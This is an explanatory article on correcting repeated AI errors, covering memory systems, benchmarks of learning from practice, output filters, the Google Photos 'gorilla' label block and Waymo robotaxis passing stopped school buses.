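With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-4B changed 6.2% of the passages for which it had retrieved an entry from the memory. Of those changes, 39% improved the text and 43% made it worse. The overall error rate still fell slightly, so the helpful changes must have removed more errors, on average, than the harmful ones added. The model had been warned that the entries might contain noise and told to use one only where the transcript already looked suspicious.

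### From MemPrompt and SERAC to agents' memories

In 2022, before current chat assistants existed, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced MemPrompt, which stored users' corrections to GPT-3. If a user asked for a word similar to another and GPT-3 gave one that only sounded similar, the user could explain that "similar" referred to meaning. The system stored this explanation with the question and added it to the prompt when someone later asked a question like it. Because the store kept the reason for the correction, it could also help with words that nobody had corrected.

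SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues published the same year, focused more on false matches. It left the original model unchanged and stored each edit separately. A trained classifier decided whether a new question fell within the scope of a stored edit. If it did, a second, smaller model answered using the edit. Otherwise, the original model answered. Questions the classifier correctly ruled out therefore got the same answers as before, but the classifier had to learn where each edit stopped applying. For the retailer, it would need to separate refurbished laptops from refurbished phones, the same problem the 12 corrections left unsolved.

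Newer systems often write their own memories. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested several ways for an agent to remember earlier tasks:

- Full history keeps every earlier message in the context window for as long as it fits.
- A notepad contains notes that the model rewrites as it goes along.
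- Mem0 extracts individual memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step.
- ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, which it updates after each problem.
- Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows.

Developers are also starting to combine these methods. OpenAI describes an experimental feature in Codex that lets Astra search earlier messages and tool results for details missing from its notes.

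### Memory systems against the full history

Asawa and colleagues built six kinds of task in which remembering earlier problems should help. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The agent is not told that the database stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that discovers this early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

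To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its memory and once starting fresh each time. If the average scores are $\bar r_m$ with memory and $\bar r_0$ without it, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, the normalised gain is

$$g = \frac{\bar r_m - \bar r_0}{r_{\max} - \bar r_0}$$

If a system scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1.0, its gain is 25%, because it improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8.

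| Model | Type of memory | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
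| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

The paper's results give only mixed support to its conclusion that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history for the same price. With Gemini, the notepad did slightly better than the full history, although the difference is within the margin of error. The evidence against ACE is stronger, since ACE cost more than three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much.

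The memories also caused errors. Agents kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback contradicted them, and some memory systems stored generalisations that were false or out of date. In the retailer's case, an agent might wrongly note after two complaints that all refurbished goods have a 14-day limit, and then keep retrieving that note for months.

Keeping the full history preserves the original evidence in case an interpretation turns out to be wrong. But these sequences contained only tens of problems, and a retailer's chats over several years wouldn't fit in a context window. The database task is closer to the retailer's problem than the average is. Claude Code achieved 43.6% of the possible gain on that task, while the best system relying on general ability alone would have had to rediscover the price rule for every question.

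### Ten games with a notebook

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, tested whether models improve with practice. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game that the benchmark covers. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play that part once.

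In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), each model played the game 10 or 30 times in a row. It had the rules, a card database and a map, and the researchers encouraged it to take notes. Only the final 20% of playthroughs counted, so the model could use the rest to experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an experienced human player, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

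The models kept repeating a basic tactical mistake. Damage in this game is called fatigue. It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A player choosing moves at random takes 3.5 and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, which left them little time for objectives.

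The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each game, and Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games. A model that rarely tries anything new may learn little from its notes, even if they are careful.

To find out whether the notes were the problem, the researchers gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later replaced the guide with a more specific one that had step-by-step instructions, and reported a larger effect without giving a figure. The original result therefore understates how much written advice can help.

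### Later results and Astra's card

The finding that models don't improve with practice is now partly out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, describes a better measure of learning. It takes a model's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs and subtracts its better score from a separate two-playthrough run, which gives the model no time to practise.

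In July this difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one version of the test, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch AI gives no margins of error for these gains. Extending the run to 18 playthroughs added little. Epoch AI also reports that more capable models take better notes.

GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to interpret. Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to an October report summarised in *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page about one of the benchmark's researchers. The card let it avoid much of the fatigue and slow travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card without getting its full value, and the best human player had also relied on it.

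Astra's perfect score shows that it found a very strong strategy, but not that it learned from practice. It could have discovered the card's strength over several games, or noticed it in the card database before the first one, and the score would be the same. The comparison between ten playthroughs and two would help distinguish these cases, but Epoch AI gives no separate learning figure for Astra. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

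The way the software manages memory can matter as much as practice does. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting the history at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was almost full. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (about 2.8 objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower (about 2.5 objectives). So keeping more of the history doesn't always help, even for strong models.

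In July, Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, criticised the models for often leaving contradictions in their notes and for recording irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. An operator who just wants a working system has no such reason to reject the suggestion.

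### Progress within a long run

Six days after Epoch AI's July report, ByteDance's Seed research team reported steady improvement in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

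Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely followed an S-shaped curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steep the curve is. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long stalls and sudden jumps.

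*S*(*t*) is the best score so far, so it can never fall. It would rise even for an agent that learned nothing, because each extra attempt is another chance to get lucky. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six attempts is 74%.

*EdgeBench* therefore compares continuous work with repeated fresh attempts, to separate the effect of experience from that of luck. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best attempt counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1, so having several chances to get lucky can't explain the whole improvement.

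Lessons learned account for only part of the 6.9-point difference. The continuous agent also kept its files, so after two hours it could build on a half-finished program that the other agent had to write again.

In one case, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves and made 224 submissions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but those 27 and the software's automatic checks together raised the score from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent used the judge's feedback to find the weakest part of its analysis, worked on that part and kept the changes that helped.

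A larger context window also helped here. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. The model could use its files in both cases, so they didn't fully replace the history it could keep in its input.

### Why the three benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks in Epoch AI's July report and *EdgeBench* measure different things, which is why one found no improvement and the other found plenty. A difference between models can't explain the results, because both tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

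Suppose an agent makes five attempts and scores 5, 8, 4, 6 and 5. Its best score so far rises from 5 to 8, an apparent improvement of 60%, but its last two attempts average 5.5, barely above its first score. *EdgeBench* uses the best score so far, while Epoch AI's original test used something close to the average of the last two attempts. The best score is appropriate if the agent can keep its best piece of work, as with a computer program. A support assistant needs the recent average, because each customer gets its latest answer rather than its best one.

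The tests also differ in what carries over. An agent in *EdgeBench* continues the same piece of work, while a model in EBR-bench starts a new game with only its notes and what remains of its history. In Continual Learning Bench, each problem is new but depends on the same hidden facts. *EdgeBench* agents receive direct feedback on what they submit, whereas a player of *Earthborne Rangers* must discover which objectives count. A later benchmark, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), tries to separate some of these effects. It measures how material retained from earlier research tasks changes an agent's starting point, exploration and final result on the next task.

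The retailer's situation most resembles Continual Learning Bench, because its customers ask different questions that depend on the same return policy, and the policy may change. The best system on that benchmark achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. But the agents in the benchmark had to discover the hidden facts themselves, while the retailer already knows that the limit is 14 days and can write it down, along with any exceptions. The retailer has much less reason to trust corrections that the assistant writes from customers' complaints, because one customer who insists that the limit is 60 days could add a new error to the store.

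## Filters and fixed rules around a model

A correction in the prompt or in a data store helps only if the model uses it properly. The retailer can instead use a filter to check each reply before the customer sees it. A filter is a separate rule or classifier that blocks, replaces or redirects a model's inputs or outputs. The model still makes the error, but the filter keeps it from reaching the customer.

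### Four kinds of filter

Filters differ in how they recognise a problem and in what they do about it:

- A blocked word or label is one that the system never shows. The retailer could ban "30 days" from every reply, but customers with new laptops would then lose a correct answer.
- A trained classifier is a second model that sorts inputs or outputs into groups. It might pick out questions about refurbished goods, or replies that give the wrong limit.
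- A fixed answer is text that staff wrote in advance, which replaces the model's own. Anyone who asks about returning a refurbished laptop would get a sentence from the returns page.
- Referral passes the conversation to a person.

Operators often combine them. For example, a classifier might recognise the question and a fixed answer might then reply to it.

An output filter doesn't change the replies it lets through, so it can damage unrelated answers only through false alarms, when it intervenes but shouldn't.

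### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose the sentence in the prompt has fixed most of the return-limit errors, and the assistant now gets 100 in every million answers wrong. The retailer adds a filter that catches 95% of wrong answers and flags 1% of good ones. For every million answers, the filter stops 95 errors but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good answers, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct.

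If *p* is the error rate, *c* the share of errors the filter catches and *f* the share of good answers it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

For half of its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one good answer in 10,500. Checking fewer answers is usually easier than making the filter that accurate. Suppose 40,000 of the million answers are about refurbished goods, half of them laptops, and all 100 errors are among these 40,000. The table shows the same filter applied to all the answers, then only to those about refurbished goods, and then to that same group before the retailer changed the prompt, when the assistant got every answer about refurbished laptops wrong.

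| Answers checked | Errors among them | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 40,000 about refurbished goods | 100 | 95 | 399 | 19% |
| The same 40,000, before the prompt change | 20,000 | 19,000 | 200 | 99% |

If staff spend two minutes on each flag, checking everything takes about 336 hours and checking only refurbished goods takes about 16. The last row shows that a filter works very well on errors that are common within a recognisable group, as repeated errors usually are, but much less well on the few errors left after another fix.

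The narrower check also misses errors in any answers it isn't applied to. Suppose the program that picks out questions about refurbished goods misses one in ten of the questions that were answered wrongly, perhaps because those customers wrote "reconditioned". The filter then stops about 86 errors instead of 95.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does with the reply. If it blocks the reply, the customer gets no answer. If it sends the full return rules instead, a customer with a new laptop still gets the right limit, but in a longer message than necessary.

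### A trained filter needs examples too

The retailer could train a classifier to recognise wrong answers about return limits, but its 12 examples fit many rules here too. The classifier would also need correct answers from similar cases, such as "30 days" for a refurbished phone. Even if it catches all 12 errors in a new test, its true catch rate could be as low as 78%, by the same calculation as for clean tests.

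Social media companies had this problem on a much larger scale. Meta AI's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) explains that a classifier for a new type of harmful post normally needed thousands or even millions of labelled examples, which took several months to collect. Meta's alternative, Few-Shot Learner, could start working within weeks. It could use a written policy alone, a policy with fewer than 50 examples, or a small set of examples for fine-tuning.

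Meta trained the system first on billions of general language examples, then on posts that its staff had labelled over the years as violating or borderline, and finally on short texts explaining a new policy. To judge a post, the system paired it with a statement such as "This is hate speech" and assessed whether the post implied that statement. One test involved posts that come close to inciting violence, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?" Few labelled examples of incitement mention teeth, so an ordinary classifier could easily miss that post.

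Meta AI reports that this method beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average, and that the system reduced how often people saw harmful posts. It doesn't give the size of that reduction or the false-alarm rate. The system needed few new examples partly because its starting point included years of labelling by Meta's staff.

Meta AI wrote at the time that there was "a long road ahead" before AI could read dozens of pages of policy and know at once how to enforce them. Current language models can easily process a page of return rules, so the retailer could give the rules to a second model and ask whether each reply breaks them. That model would still flag some replies that follow the rules, and the retailer would have to pay to run it on every reply it checks.

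### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015, Jacky Alciné, a New York software developer, found that Google's new Photos app had labelled him and another Black person "gorillas". According to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the app had also tagged dogs as horses, but labelling Black people as apes repeated an old racist insult. Google apologised, and one of its executives, Yonatan Zunger, said it was working on "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

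Google's immediate fix was to block the label "gorilla". DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it* recounts that when Wired looked into the matter in 2018, Google confirmed the label had been blocked since 2015. By 2018 Google had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

The New York Times tested the app again in 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the photos showed primates. Apple's photo app had much the same gap, returning a result for "gorilla" only when the word itself appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

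The block was completely reliable, because an app that never shows a label can't apply it to the wrong person. But it also stopped people from searching for their own photos of gorillas and, after Google extended the block, of other primates.

Whether blocking the label was a good decision depends on how harmful the error is compared with how useful the label is. Suppose the app correctly labelled 10,000 photos of apes for every person it mislabelled as an ape. Blocking the label would then be right if one such insult did more harm than 10,000 correct labels did good. It is reasonable to think so, since people can find their zoo photos by date.

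A block is harder to defend as a substitute for repairing the recognition itself. For *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, a separate image-labelling service, with cartoon characters. Darkening a character's skin was usually enough to make the service label it as an animal. The service labelled one picture of darker-skinned characters "Mammals", which a block on "gorilla" would not have caught. Google called the result unacceptable and said it was investigating.

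The test used drawings, so it doesn't show that Google Photos made the same mistake with photographs. But it does show that blocking a label is a narrow fix, since the same confusion can appear under another word. The cause is also uncertain. PetaPixel attributes the 2015 error to too few photos of Black people in the training data, while Kayser-Bril argues that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

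A narrower rule might have removed fewer correct labels. When Kayser-Bril tested Apple's software on two versions of a picture, it labelled both "People", but also labelled the darker-skinned version "Animals". A program could hide ape labels only on pictures that also have the label "People". Users would lose the ape label on photos of a visitor standing next to a gorilla, but keep it on photos of the gorilla alone. However, this rule works only if the system recognises every person as a person, and poor recognition of dark-skinned faces was one of the problems Google had promised to fix.

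### Hiding uncertain answers

Google used a milder filter for another mistake. In 2020, Google Vision labelled an image of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the object a "tool" when experimenters lightened the skin. According to Nicolas Kayser-Bril's AlgorithmWatch article *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, most training sets contained very few pictures of hand-held thermometers, which were specialist items before the pandemic. He reports that Google now shows the "gun" label only when the software's confidence score is high.

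A threshold of this kind preserves more correct labels than a complete block, but it still removes correct labels that the software is unsure about. WTOP News' *Data Doctors* (2026), an advice column, describes this effect in Google Photos, where search hides pictures below a confidence threshold. If the software is 90% sure that a photo shows dolphins and 80% sure that it was taken in Greece, and the two judgements are independent, it is 72% sure of both. With a threshold of 75%, searching for "dolphin" or "Greece" would find the photo, but searching for "dolphins in Greece" would not.

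A threshold also can't stop mistakes the model makes with high confidence. The retailer's assistant outputs "30 days" on nearly every run, so hiding its low-confidence answers would let the error through and might remove good answers to other questions.

Google Photos has changed since the newspaper's 2023 test. *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024) announced a new search based on Google's Gemini models, and *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that people who have opted into the new search can now switch between it and the classic one. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on either search. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) includes a complaint that the new search struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. Google may still block the label, or the search may just be poor, since people have trouble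 finding other things with it too.

### Sending a suspicious step back to the model

A filter can also make the model try again. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to detect mistakes in three-digit addition just before the model wrote its answer.

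One probe could often recover the first digit of the right sum even when the model was about to write a different digit. The researchers checked whether such probes were just doing the addition. Probes could recover the two numbers being added at an early layer, but they could recover the sum reliably only at later layers. This suggests that the model had worked out at least part of the right answer and failed to use it. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, most of the error detectors were right over 90% of the time.

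Sun and colleagues then used a detector trained on plain sums to check 685 steps from word problems. It flagged 200 steps, 178 of them wrong and 22 right. After each flagged step, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. With the best wordings, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). Four of the five wordings left all 22 right answers intact. The fifth, which told the model that the step was "definitely wrong", fixed only 16 errors and made one right answer wrong.

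The detector was much better at finding errors than the model was at fixing them. When the model retried, it usually failed again, even though its internal activity contained information about the right answer.

The test steps were also roughly half right and half wrong, which makes the detector look more precise than it would be in use. In the model's normal output on these problems, only about 6% of properly formatted steps were wrong. Assuming exactly half of the test steps were wrong, the detector caught 52% of the errors and flagged 6.4% of the right steps. At those rates, 1,000 properly formatted steps of normal output would produce about 31 correct flags and 60 false alarms.

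Trying again would fix about four of the 31 errors. It might do no harm to the other 60 steps, but 22 successes out of 22 are too few to be sure. The model could still spoil up to 13% of right answers when told to redo them, which would be about eight of the 60. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would reduce errors overall in normal use.

The retailer couldn't use this kind of probe because it can't read a rented model's internal activity. That activity would also need to contain some trace of the right answer or of the model's uncertainty, and this model probably never learned the 14-day limit.

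### When a fixed rule is the best fix

An operator who only needs correct sums would do better to use a calculator than to ask the model again. A program can read "123 + 456" in the model's output and calculate the sum exactly. A calculator would not have helped Sun and colleagues, because they wanted to know what the network represents.

A fixed rule is the best correction when a program can easily recognise the condition and the operator knows the right output. Free text makes the condition hard to recognise, because a customer may write "reconditioned notebook" or mention only at the end that the laptop was refurbished. But if the customer has logged in and selected an order, the program can read the product's category from the order record, however the question is worded. A few lines of code can then add 14 days to the delivery date and state the last day for a return.

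The program should replace whatever the model wrote about the limit. If it only adds a sentence with the correct limit, the customer may see both 14 days and 30 days. It should also take the number from the database that the returns department uses, because a limit typed into the code will be wrong for every customer as soon as the policy changes.

Some questions don't fit the rule. A person who hasn't bought anything yet has no order record, so the assistant must still rely on the sentence in its prompt. If another customer says the laptop arrived damaged, someone has to judge whether the usual limit applies, which is a reason to refer the chat to a member of staff. People make mistakes too, as when a human adviser gave a robotaxi the wrong answer.

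Rules become harder to manage as they accumulate. One rule for refurbished laptops is easy to understand, but 100 rules for products, countries and holiday periods will sometimes overlap, and someone has to decide which one takes priority.

Unlike a fine-tuned correction, a fixed rule still works when the supplier replaces the model. But it hides whether the new model still makes the mistake. The retailer should therefore record what the model wrote before the rule changed it, so that staff can tell when they no longer need the rule.

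## Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

When rules overlap, a mistake about which one takes priority can become a repeated error. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave this explanation after its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is signaling with flashing red lights and a stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus). Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

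### Incidents in Atlanta and Austin

Atlanta's school district reported six incidents between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). One of them, on 22 September, led to a federal investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

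NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers put the rate at 1.5 a week. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus.

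### One update and a recall

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

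Waymo's engineers found this in October while investigating a rise in incidents. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus over getting out of its way.

According to the Austin letter of 20 November, five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because all 19 violations happened by 14 November and some cars did not get the new software until 17 November. A violation on 1 December, reported in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, is much stronger evidence because every car had the update by then.

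The district also demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo would do so and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall but refused to suspend service, according to a district official quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

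The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Its remedy was the update they had already received in November, so the recall didn't change how they drove.

### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he said. By mid-January 2026, Austin's total had reached 24 violations.

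In a January statement, Waymo said it was still reviewing the recordings it had collected, which it described as "various light patterns and conditions". Nothing in the statement indicates that Waymo had already used them to change the software, so the later violations can't show that the system failed to learn from them.

The recordings were also limited to seven buses in a parking lot. They could show how signals differ between manufacturers, but not what happens when a car approaches a bus from a side street while other traffic is moving.

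### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction on a wide street in Austin. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the encounter from video.

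The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed.

So the software did the right thing at first, and referring an uncertain case to a person made the outcome worse. But the assistant's mistake may not be the only cause, because Waymo's designers had chosen to let one answer send the car past a bus with its stop arms still out. The NTSB's preliminary report does not cover whether the car's own system had recognised the arms, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

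### The recall query

NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, on 6 November 2026. NHTSA wrote in its summary that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". In early December, NHTSA still listed the query as open, with no activity since the day it began.

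NHTSA gave no total, but public figures suggest a minimum. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 incidents before 17 November 2025. If NHTSA's count includes all of these, at least 26 more must have happened afterwards, far more than the five Austin recorded between then and mid-January.

The fix may have had an effect even though most of the incidents came after it. That period lasted almost a year, and NHTSA had meanwhile asked Waymo to report every incident it knew of, which may have revealed more of them.

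### Which incidents have a known cause

In its recall filing, Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. It also mentioned an incident on 22 September that brought no citation. If all of these are among the 25 incidents in Austin and Atlanta, the fault accounts for about half of the 25.

| Incidents | Cause given so far |
|---|---|
| Atlanta, from May 2025 until the August release | None |
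| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November | The software moved the car to avoid blocking the bus |
| Cars that passed without visibly slowing | None that fits |
| Austin, 1 December | None |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote assistant, investigation continuing |
| Austin, 14 January 2026 | None, investigation continuing |
| Other incidents after the update | The recall query is meant to find out |

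The cause that Waymo gave can't explain the earliest Atlanta incidents, which happened before the August release in which Waymo says the behaviour first appeared. The third row comes from *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, an essay by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years. He points out that many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or slowed, whereas the filing describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) describes a December video in which the car stopped only after it had passed the bus.

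### Whether scarce examples were to blame

The fault in the filing looks like a regression rather than a shortage of examples. By Waymo's account, the same features had not caused this behaviour before August. An update to one part of the system then broke something that had worked, as also happens with new versions of language models. Waymo fixed it by changing which goal took priority. The new prediction method may have had too few examples of school buses, but the filing has no information about how Waymo developed it.

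Scarce data is a more plausible explanation for the cars that didn't slow down. Stopped school buses are a small part of what a robotaxi encounters, and their lights differ between manufacturers. A system trained on too few examples might fail to recognise some signals. Waymo's decision to record light patterns in December and the question that the car sent on 12 January both suggest that the company's engineers considered this possible. But Waymo has not published a finding that poor recognition caused any of the incidents.

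Koopman speculates that the trouble came from a move to end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from camera images to steering. He had predicted that such systems would improve at ordinary driving but be hard to correct in rare situations. His hypothesis is reasonable and, if correct, would make this case very similar to the problem of fine-tuning a language model on a few corrections. But he offers no direct evidence for it and says that Waymo has revealed little about its design.

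### Waymo's safety record and Koopman's criticism

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. The company says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. According to the recall filing, none of the incidents linked to the fault led to a collision.

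These figures are relevant to whether Waymo should suspend its service. If passengers switched to human drivers for eight hours each school day, the extra crashes might do more harm than Waymo's cars do near school buses. But a low average crash rate can't show that the cars handle stopped school buses well, because such encounters make up so little of their driving.

Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in every situation, not just on average. A robotaxi company defines the conditions in which its cars may drive, such as certain streets or types of weather, and he thinks Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses until its cars could handle them. Waymo could have avoided bus routes at school times, for example, or treated every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. The second rule would sometimes leave a car waiting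 behind an empty parked bus, but that would be a minor drawback if the rule reliably prevented the dangerous error.

He also says the company failed at two fixes, the November update and the December recall. The recall filing shows that they were the same fix, so the later incidents are evidence of only one failed fix.

Whether the cars do better than human drivers is harder to settle. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the update had made them better than people at this task, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman replies with a rough comparison in which 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin come to 12%, while about 1% of human drivers there get such a ticket. But robotaxis drive more, since two million miles a week among 3,067 vehicles is about 650 miles each, while a typical private car might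 cover 250. Adjusting for mileage reduces the difference from twelvefold to nearly fivefold, which still favours human drivers.

Koopman also quotes an Austin police official, who said that about 98% of people ticketed for passing a bus did not get a second ticket. He takes this as a sign that people are "more trainable" than a robotaxi. But if only 1% of drivers get a ticket, about 99% of those with one ticket would avoid a second even if they had learned nothing. The yearly total is better evidence that fines work, because it fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 to a little over 7,000 after the district installed its cameras.

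Waymo also claimed that its performance had shown "material improvement" since the update. Austin's early numbers don't show whether this is true. Five more violations had occurred by mid-January, in about 5.5 weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, about eight would be expected, and there would be a 17% chance of five or fewer.

### Reliability, generality and locality

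Waymo could test the fix's reliability by replaying the 12 cited encounters in a simulator and checking that the updated car stays stopped. The filing mentions "successful validation" before release but doesn't describe the tests. None of the later incidents has a published cause that matches the original fault, so the fix may have been completely reliable in this narrow sense.

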